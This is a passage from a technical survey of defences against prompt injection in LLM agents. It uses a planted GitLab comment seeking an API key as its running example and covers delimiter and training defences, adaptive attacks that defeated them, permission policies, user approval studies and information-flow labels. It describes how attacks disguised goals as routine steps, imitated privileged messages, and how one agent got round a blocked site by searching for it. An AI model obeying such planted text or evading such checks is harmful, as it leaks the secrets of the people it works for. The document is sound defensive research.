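The issue-745 agent is a confused deputy in this sense. Its authority comes from the developer, the stranger names the key file, and the kernel checks the developer's permission. Hardy's compiler was easier to repair, though, because a programmer could find the line that opened the debugging file and make it use the user's authority. The harness has no such line, because the stranger's request is combined with the developer's authority inside the model, and the resulting tool call doesn't record who made the request.

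David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. An agent with a stranger's comment in its context could then do little more than read public issues. It would lose access to the key file, but also to the shell it needs to test whether the stranger's bug report is correct.

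### Useful instructions in data

A rule that the agent never follows instructions found in data would prevent it from doing ordinary work. An agent that ignored the third-party descriptions of its MCP tools couldn't use those tools. If the developer asks for a connection to a payment service, most of the job is following the manual's instructions to request an access token and attach it to every call. Issue 745 might also contain a comment that issue 612 explains the cause. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both.

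A useful change of plan and an attack seem to differ in the origin of the text that triggered the change and in the scope of the change, but neither criterion is enough alone. Following the pointer to issue 612 is fine even if it comes from the same stranger who wants the API key, because reading another public issue does little harm. A tool description that sends the agent to the key file is an attack even if it comes from a supplier the developer chose. For ordinary programs, a policy called control-flow integrity addresses a related problem by restricting where in the code a program may jump. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no equivalent policy for deciding which new instructions an agent should accept.

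Browsers are the closest precedent, since they run third-party code on almost every page. Christodorescu and colleagues list the protections. A Content Security Policy lets a site's owner state where scripts may come from. The same-origin policy limits which data a page's code can read from other sites. A sandboxed frame isolates embedded content such as an advertisement, and Subresource Integrity rejects a script that has changed since the site's developer approved it.

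These protections depend on a reliable origin for each new instruction and a sandbox in which to follow it, and agents have neither. A browser fetches a script from an explicit address over a connection that authenticates the server. A harness can record that some text came from GitLab, but the page mixes the maintainers' words with the stranger's, and once the model has formed a plan from all of it, nobody can reliably say which sentence led to which tool call. A framed advertisement runs in a compartment with fewer rights than the page around it, whereas an instruction in the context can draw on every tool the agent has. A website also has an owner who chooses its scripts, which is important because a script included directly, without a frame, runs with the full rights of the page. A developer who types one sentence to an agent has made no comparable choice about the instructions that enter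 its context.

### Model-level defences

Most attempts to separate instructions from data are model-level defences, which depend on how a language model interprets its input. The simplest use delimiters. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, marks outside text with special characters or tokens, which the prompt explains to the model. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. *LTBD* (2026) trains the delimiters, adjusting only the embeddings (numerical representations) of four marker tokens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

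The instruction hierarchy changes the model itself. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's version assigns a privilege level to each kind of message, such as system, developer, user and tool response. The model is trained to obey the more privileged message when two conflict, so it should follow the user when a tool response contradicts them. The scheme resembles a processor's privilege levels, except that the model itself has to enforce them.

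StruQ uses reserved tokens to mark separate instruction and data sections, and ordinary software removes any imitation of those tokens from the data. Its developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data section contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses similar examples but trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the planted instruction. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that StruQ needs a retrained model and a modified interface, which a developer who rents a closed model may not be able to get.

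*ASIDE* (2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the architecture. An LLM first converts each token to a vector, and normally the same word gets the same vector wherever it comes from. ASIDE rotates the vectors of all data tokens, so a word in the stranger's comment enters the model as a different vector from the same word in the developer's request. Because the rotation marks every data token and no text can remove it, it is closer to a no-execute bit than a delimiter is. But the later layers still have to learn to treat rotated tokens as data.

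### Definitions of separation

To say whether any of this works, researchers need a definition of "separate". Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short text that looks like a task, and compare the model's output when the probe is in the data with its output when the probe is in the instructions:

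$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two output distributions differ, and the expectation averages over a distribution $p$ of test cases. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero, because its output doesn't depend on which input contained the probe.

Nobody can compute this score directly, so Zverev and colleagues use probes, which are requests whose answer contains a telltale word. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the text ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the model's answer contains "murder", the model has followed the request in the data. The practical score counts only cases in which the telltale word appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which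 the word is absent when the probe is in the data.

On 9,160 such cases, the models of the time scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures. Fine-tuning raised the average for seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%. With a carefully chosen prompt, GPT-4 rose from 20.8% to 95.3% and became more useful, though it still obeyed the data in hundreds of cases. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test cases, which may have given it an advantage.

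The score is an average over harmless questions, but an attacker can choose the worst case. Following any instruction in the data also lowers the score, even when an agent sensibly follows the payment service's manual.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, propose a different property, Semantic-Faithful Control. It concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request, authorise a tool call or write to memory. If two pieces of untrusted text mean the same thing, the model must make the same decision for both, even if one is in plain English and the other in an unusual encoding. They claim to prove that no mechanism inside a standard LLM can guarantee this. One step concerns recovering the origin of a piece of text from the model's internal state. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest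 possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same internal states and 0 if the two are indistinguishable. At a TV of 0.98, the model would misjudge the origin at least 1% of the time.

This is a weaker impossibility result than it sounds. The overlap is obvious for single words, because "the" has the same vector in an instruction and in a comment. But later layers take account of the surrounding text, including any unforgeable markers, and Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the internal states overlap in those layers. Their property also misses much of the problem, because a model that always obeyed the stranger, in every encoding, would satisfy it. Their more convincing argument is that finite training can't guarantee a model's behaviour across the unlimited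 ways to phrase something. The theorem doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block attention between them, or leave authorisation to software outside the model.

### Adaptive evaluations

Developers of defences often test them on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Two of the defences address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the other ten address prompt injection.

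Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce new candidates. One version trains an LLM to write better attacks by reinforcement learning, and another has an LLM mutate the most promising texts, as in a genetic algorithm. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how little computing power it would take.

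| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters around part of the input | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | over 95% |
| StruQ | Training with separate sections | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on preferred answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A second model screens for attacks | over 90% each |
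| PIGuard | A second model screens for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On the benchmark's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attempts, and the reported figure for Meta SecAlign was 2%. The adaptive percentages come from a long search, so they don't mean that a single attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues didn't test every defence the same way. In StruQ's test, for instance, the attack only had to make the model print a certain phrase.

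Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's goal as a routine step the user's task required, which gets around a defence that only reminds the model of that task. Others imitated a message from a more privileged source. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded every time.

These were mostly add-on defences, and some of them protected fairly weak models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, which tested leading models from late 2025. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%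 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants also broke a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign. Their task was easier than the GitLab stranger's would be, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for.

For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can't query the target may therefore succeed by developing attacks on a different, more robust model.

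The newest results come mainly from the companies that make the models. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacked. GPT-Red earned a reward when its planted text hijacked an agent, and the defending models earned one when they resisted and finished their task. GPT-Red could change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and could test drafts before submitting an attack. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios based on the competition, under 4% of attempts succeeded. None of the human participants' old attacks succeeded when replayed. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and held out the stronger half, along with all agentic coding scenarios, for testing. On these and other held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace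 and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

The Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's system card shows much less progress. Schneier on Security quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 had already been trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, which may partly explain why the difference is small. Another possible reason is that the training helps mostly against attacks like GPT-Red's. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, and neither set of figures is conclusive.

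Researchers outside those companies have also found large differences between models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an environment for testing attacks on agents. It reports that in tasks involving court filings and privileged emails, planted instructions succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own developer's harness. Some low rates are misleading. Attacks on a weaker open model succeeded only 30.9% of the time because it often missed the planted text altogether.

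### Would better training be enough?

There is a serious case that it would. Attack success rates have fallen quickly, to 0.2% per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The training-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had learned from fixed or weak attacks, and the same researchers point out that image classifiers did gain real robustness once developers generated fresh attacks during training. GPT-Red does the same for agents, on a scale comparable to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs after pretraining. People also receive instructions and data through the same channel, and most office workers don't wire money just because an email asks them to. Only something that understands the text can judge whether to follow a pointer to issue 612. Controls outside the model also take engineering effort and can block legitimate work.

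*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that training substantially reduces successful attacks but should not be relied on alone. Relying on training alone would make permission depend on how a model interprets ambiguous language, and rewording can change that interpretation. Image classifiers became robust only to the kinds of attack used in their training, and attackers can always write a new kind of text. Low success rates also add up over repeated attempts, as the earlier calculation showed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Many firms likewise back up the office worker's judgement by requiring a second signature on large payments.

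The importance of the remaining risk depends on what the agent can do. Most projects can tolerate a 0.2% chance of a misleading summary, but they may not be able to tolerate the same chance of publishing an API key, particularly if the agent reads hundreds of public comments a day. System-level defences such as CaMeL and FIDES, which software outside the model enforces, are better for such actions. They restrict what outside text can cause the agent to do even when the model fails to recognise an attack.

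## Security policies for tasks stated in natural language

Software outside the model can block a harmful action only if it has a rule against that action. On a phone or a server, somebody wrote the rule long before the request arrived. But an agent's task may exist only as a sentence the user just typed, and the user can change it halfway through.

### What Android permissions take for granted

Android's developers define a list of permissions, such as reading the contacts or using the camera. An app's developer declares which ones the app needs, and the user accepts or refuses them at installation or, for sensitive permissions in newer versions, while the app runs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an app generally has one purpose and performs a fixed set of tasks. Its developer knows those tasks, and a reviewer can read the code to find out why the app requests a permission.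 A request that doesn't fit the app's purpose, such as a torch app requesting the contacts, is probably a sign of a problem.

Nobody can prepare such a declaration for an agent. The company that built the coding agent did not know about issue 745, and there is no code to review because the model chooses its steps as it runs. The set of possible operations is also open-ended. An Android app has to reach protected data through a known set of system services, whereas an agent can combine tools in new ways, visit any web address and put almost anything in a shell command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people state an agent's limits in words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", which depend on context and which formal policy languages can't express.

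### Reply to the issue, then summarise it

In their version of the example, Christodorescu and colleagues write out the policy for a browser agent that has to comment on issue 745. It may open the issue and write in the comment box, and it may do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. For the coding agent, suppose the developer first types "reply to issue 745" and later "summarise it". The narrowest policies might be:

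| Permission | "Reply to issue 745" | "Summarise it" |
|---|---|---|
| Read issue 745 and its comments | Yes | Yes |
| Post a comment on issue 745 | Yes, once | No |
| Use the shell, other files, saved notes or other issues | No | No |

Under either policy, the stranger can't get the API key even if the model obeys the planted instruction, because no rule lets the agent open the key file. The stranger might still influence the wording of the reply.

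But the left-hand policy is already an interpretation of the developer's sentence, which leaves open whether the reply should say if the bug is fixed. If it should, the agent has to read the source code and perhaps run a test, which would require the shell.

The follow-up request for a summary doesn't require posting anything, so the agent should lose that permission. If the harness only ever adds permissions, a long session will leave the agent with far more than its current task needs. But something has to interpret "summarise it" to work out the new policy. If a model does this by reading the whole context, it will also read the stranger's comment, which claims that a good summary requires the contents of the key file.

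The harness could clear the context and start again from the new sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but with the drawback that the agent loses its earlier work. Here the agent would also lose track of what "it" refers to. Alternatively, the harness could keep the agent's context but give the policy-writing model only what the developer typed. That is enough for "summarise it", but not for "do what the maintainer suggests in her last comment", because the permissions for that task depend on text the developer didn't write.

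### Who writes the policy

A fixed configuration is the simplest source of a policy, and a stranger's comment can't change it, but it has to suit every task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) compared two fixed policies with Conseca, their system that generates a policy for each request. They gave a Linux agent 20 tasks involving files and email. Without a policy, it completed 14.0 of them on average. A fixed policy that forbade all changes reduced this to zero, because every task required some change. A policy that forbade only deletion let the agent complete 12.2 tasks, but also let it obey a planted email that asked it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

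With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 tasks and forwarded those messages only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and used hand-written tasks, but it shows why a policy for each task is attractive.

Conseca uses an LLM to write a security policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and email addresses. The LLM never receives the contents of emails. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable and why. Ordinary software then checks each proposed action against the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this design can't predict the actions needed for a task such as carrying out the requests in a manager's email.

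A person can also declare the task's limits in a structured form. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a design in which whoever starts a session lists the resources and types of action that belong to the task, and the model can't infer or extend the list. Muruaga tested the design by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the results don't depend on whether the attack would have fooled the model. The declared limits reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. They also reduced task completion by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. Somebody still has to write the declaration, which involves much of the work that users hope to avoid by stating tasks in natural language.

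Finally, a person can approve actions one at a time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems that can vary by user and five commercial agents. It found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the products.

### How Progent writes and changes rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines two of these sources. A model writes the rules, and an approver decides on some of the changes. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on the arguments, and may specify what happens when it blocks a call. For the task "reply to issue 745", one rule could allow the tool that reads issues if the issue number is 745, and another could allow the tool that posts comments under the same condition.

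When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool and applies any "forbid" rules first. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. This check does not use a model. By default the agent receives an error message and can try something else, so a blocked attack doesn't have to end the task.

An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After a tool call, it may propose a new policy. It decides before seeing the tool's result whether an update could be necessary, and reads the result only if so. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent needs permission to read those emails and post a message.

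An attacker could try to obtain new permissions in exactly the same way, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Otherwise $P'$ allows at least one call that $P$ did not, and Progent treats it as an expansion that needs approval. The comparison is exact because the rules are logical conditions on tool names and arguments. For each tool, an SMT solver (a program that checks whether a logical formula can be satisfied) searches for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the stranger's comment leads the model to add the key file to the policy, the solver detects the expansion. Permissions therefore cannot expand without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

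This is a guarantee, but narrowing a policy can still be harmful. If the current policy lets the agent message anyone, an update that lets it message only the attacker's address also narrows the policy, so Progent would apply it without asking for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attacker's success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% of attacked tasks, and the agent remained about as useful. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

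The experiment behind the 1.0% figure didn't test monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The figure therefore shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies against these attacks, even after reading the attackers' text. Three adaptive attacks on the policy writer raised the success rate only slightly, although Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a longer search might raise it further. Fewer attacks succeeded when Progent denied all expansions than when it approved them all.

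Attack success fell to zero when a human reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. However, Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject any malicious address. They also removed two attacks that merely steer the agent towards a different hotel, since Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that an adversarial tool result may cause Progent's updates to relax the security constraints, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver prevents silent relaxation, but it can't determine whether an expansion is a good idea. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so an approver would see few requests, but this doesn't show whether people would judge them well.

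### What people approve

The best data on approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, and that users who see many such requests stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated classifier the default for most individual and team subscriptions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, though people reject plans for many reasons besides security.

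Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

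Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers risked less than developers working on their own code. The low stakes might explain part of the 13.6%, but not why people became less careful as the session went on.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, which can make a prompt hard to judge even for someone who reads it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

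People could instead set rules in advance, as they do on a phone. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, and 53.9% were blocked. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and 39.6% were blocked, the lowest share of the three groups.

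Participants chose "ask" for 114 of these 140 rules, so most of the rules didn't settle in advance whether an action was allowed. When the assistant asked, participants approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made participants more confident that anything they were still asked about was acceptable, but the study can't show this. The study was also small, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately.

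Human approval is therefore a fairly weak source of policy, especially when an agent asks often. A few requests that describe real consequences would probably work better. Progent's low number of expansions helps keep requests few, but it would help less if the user had to read the rules in their formal notation.

### When a policy matches the request

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a test for whether a generated policy is correct. Let $N$ be the natural-language request and $P$ the formal policy. They should agree on every authorisation decision:

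$$N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s \iff P \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the system can reach. If $P$ permits more than $N$, an attacker can use the excess. If it permits less, the agent may be unable to finish the task.

An example policy in Tsai and Bagdasarian's paper is both too loose and too strict. The user, Alice, asks the agent to respond to any urgent work emails. The generated rule lets the agent send an email if the sender's name contains "alice", the recipient is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". According to the model's explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work contacts, but Conseca would enforce the rule as written and accept any address at the company. It would also block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down".

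The test is hard to apply for three reasons. One is grounding, because whether the policy matches the request depends on definitions that the request rarely supplies. If the developer says not to reveal anything sensitive in the reply to issue 745, somebody has to define "sensitive" for her files. Even everyday categories are difficult to apply. Yan built an LLM classifier that labels tools by consequence, such as spending or deletion, and ran it ten times on each of 20 tools. It gave the ten clear tools the same labels every time, but it gave five of the ten difficult ones different action labels from run to run. In a simulation, a rule that banned a category failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

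Even with fixed definitions, a program that checks whether $P$ matches $N$ has to interpret $N$, so its verdict is also probabilistic. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a formal policy language. The system uses ordinary software to find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second LLM to judge whether the policy matches the instructions' meaning.

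*RAISE* (2026) makes exact checks possible by comparing the generated policy with reference policies. If $R$ is a reference policy and $D$ is the set of requests it covers, the policy can face three kinds of check:

- Ceiling: $A(P) \cap D \subseteq A(R)$, so within $D$ it allows nothing that $R$ doesn't.
- Floor: $A(R) \cap D \subseteq A(P)$, so within $D$ it allows everything that $R$ does.
- Liveness: $A(P) \cap A(R) \cap D \neq \varnothing$, so it allows at least one of the requests that $R$ does.

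For issue 745, a ceiling could exclude the key file and a floor could guarantee that the agent can post its reply. These checks are useful because people can often state a few firm limits without describing the whole task. They don't remove the translation problem, since somebody still has to write the reference policies. If the ceiling and floor were the same policy and covered every request, passing both checks would prove that the generated policy matched it exactly, but then there would be no need to generate one.

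The remaining obstacle is synthesis, or producing $P$ from $N$. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a translator that can revise its policies as the task changes and has a known limit on how far they can differ from the request. Several systems reduce the model's role without providing such a limit. In *FAVA* (2026), an LLM only converts the task into a structured description of permissions, and a solver makes the authorisation decisions. If the LLM misreads the task, the solver's decisions will follow correctly from the wrong description. In *ActGov* (2026), an LLM drafts and revises policies, and a revision takes effect only after formal verification.

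*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways to verify that a policy matches the user's intent, none of which comes with guarantees yet. The system could show the user a readable version of the policy to approve or narrow, experts could prepare templates for common tasks, or researchers could develop a formal semantics for requests in ordinary language. For issue 745, a template for "reply to an issue" seems the most practical option unless the reply depends on running a test.

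The harness can enforce a rule as deterministically as a kernel checks permissions, but the model's step from the developer's sentence to the rule is probabilistic. If the key file is in the project's folder and the model interprets "reply to issue 745" to include reading every file there, the harness will always let the agent open the key file.

This is still better than asking a model to judge each action. If the policy writer sees only the developer's words, the stranger can't influence the policy, however many comments they post, and can benefit only if a rule happens to be too loose. That advantage is much smaller if the policy writer also reads the issue's comments, as Progent's does when it updates a policy. The solver will flag any new permission that the stranger's comments lead the policy writer to add, but the decision may then fall to a developer who has already clicked through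 fifty prompts.

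## Checking actions and tracking information

A rule such as "the agent may post one reply to issue 745" also needs a place where software can check it. The reply passes through several layers of software between the model's decision and GitLab's server, and each layer handles it in a different form. The layer that could enforce a rule often lacks the information needed to interpret the action. Security researchers call this the semantic gap.

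### One reply at four layers

An agent that works through a browser posts its reply by clicking a button, which makes the browser send the web server a message called an HTTP request. A coding agent usually makes a tool call instead, and the harness sends the request. Either way, a program makes system calls to have the kernel send data over the network.

| Layer | The reply at this layer | What a check can decide | What it can't decide |
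|---|---|---|---|
| Click | A click at some position on the screen | Whether the agent may click there | Whether the button posts, deletes or publishes something |
| HTTP request | A request to GitLab's address for new comments, with the text inside | Which site, action and issue are involved | Where the text came from |
| Tool call | `post_comment(issue=745, body="...")` | Which tool and issue are involved | Whether another tool could do the same thing |
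| System call | Encrypted bytes on their way to GitLab's server | Whether this program may contact that server | Whether the bytes post a comment or delete the project |

Clicks are a poor basis for rules about what a browser agent may do. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out that permission to click at position (246, 1023) means nothing by itself, because the button at that position depends on the page and screen size. They also looked at a real attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, in which text in a public GitHub issue led the agent to fetch the user's private email address from the website Hacker News. When they tried to prevent this in another browser agent by forbidding it to navigate to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

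A check on system calls is hard to avoid, because even a shell command needs the kernel to reach the network, but the kernel has very little information about what the action is for. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) gives some examples. A planted instruction in a tool's result is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. The kernel can't distinguish a permitted file write whose content comes from a poisoned note from any other permitted write. When an agent hands a task to a second agent with more permissions, the kernel handles it as one program sending a message to another.

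A tool call has a clear meaning, but a rule for `post_comment` does not cover a shell command that sends the same request to GitLab. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell can therefore get around most rules about its other tools.

Ordinary systems handle the gap between high-level rules and low-level actions by having several layers, each with rules in its own terms. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of a kernel that controls which files a browser may write, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns a sentence directly into low-level actions, so there is no established layer in between to enforce a rule such as "reply, but don't reveal anything private".

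### Checking HTTP requests

Meng and colleagues designed ceLLMate, their system for confining browser agents, to check HTTP requests. However the agent reaches a button, the browser normally sends a request to make the resulting change to the user's account, and requests have fairly stable meanings. On GitLab, for instance, a POST request to the address for SSH keys adds a login key to the user's account.

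ceLLMate uses a browser extension to intercept every request from the agent's session and allow it, block it or test a condition. Meng and colleagues propose that websites publish an "agent sitemap", a list that gives each security-relevant request a name, such as "PlaceOrder", for policies to refer to. To enforce a $50 limit on an Amazon order, the extension reads the total from the checkout page, because the request doesn't contain it. It can also count requests to stop the agent from placing two $49 orders.

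The ceLLMate paper describes a test on GitLab in which an agent was asked to post the comment "we are working on it" on an issue. Scripts for 12 harmful goals, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, simulated an attacker in full control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. A series of 11 page visits took 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300.

This is good evidence that the enforcement works, though all 12 goals needed actions that the policy plainly forbade. The design also depends on websites publishing complete sitemaps, and it doesn't cover WebSockets, a separate channel that many sites use for live updates. It assumes that the agent can't read local files, so it doesn't apply to the coding agent on issue 745. ceLLMate also doesn't check the content of comments that a policy permits. If a browser agent may read a private issue and comment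 on a public one, the stranger can ask it to copy the private issue into a public comment, and every request will satisfy the policy.

### From access to flow

Access control decides whether a program may read a file or use a tool. Information-flow control restricts where the information may go afterwards. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that needs an API key to upload a finished program to a server. Access control has to let the agent use the key, since the task requires it, but the developer wants the key to go only to that server.

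The main models date from the 1970s and also grew out of military computing. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working for the US Air Force, published a model of secrecy. Its two central rules are that a program may not read data above its own level and may not write data below it. The second rule protects against a program that its user is allowed to run but that secretly copies classified text into a public file.

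Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses the rules to protect integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. This would stop an agent from reading the stranger's comment at all. Biba also described a looser policy, in which a program may read anything but drops to the trust level of the least trustworthy data it has read. David C recommends a similar rule for agents, that privileges should fall while the model processes an outsider's text.

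Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives the general mathematics. Every piece of data has a label, and a relation $\sqsubseteq$ states which labels may flow to which others. Any two labels $a$ and $b$ have a join, written $a \sqcup b$, the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Data computed from two sources gets the join of their labels. A set of labels with these properties is, apart from some technicalities, a lattice.

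### Labels for issue 745

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine integrity and secrecy in one label. Data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and public (L, for low secrecy) or secret (H, for high). For issue 745, the labels would be:

| Data | Label |
|---|---|
| The developer's request | (T, L) |
| The comments on the issue | (U, L) |
| The API key | (T, H) |
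| Anything computed from the comments and the key | (U, H) |

The last row follows from the join $(U,L)\sqcup(T,H)=(U,H)$. A mixture is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and secret if any part is secret.

Costa and colleagues then give two example policies. The first protects integrity: a consequential tool call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The second protects secrecy. If $S$ is the set of people who may read some data and $R$ is the set of people who would receive it, the agent may send the data only if

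$$R \subseteq S$$

Only the developer may read the key, but anyone can read a comment on a public issue. A reply computed from the key and the stranger's comment therefore breaks both policies, so the harness never sends it, regardless of how the model interpreted the comment.

Suppose instead that the agent never opens the key file and writes an honest summary. The secrecy policy permits the reply, since everything in it is public. But the integrity policy blocks it, because the model wrote it after reading an untrusted comment. The developer could drop the integrity policy, but then the stranger could make the agent do anything that doesn't reveal a secret, such as deleting a branch of the project. Most of the engineering in later systems is an attempt to avoid choosing between blocking harmless replies and allowing such attacks.

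### How labels spread

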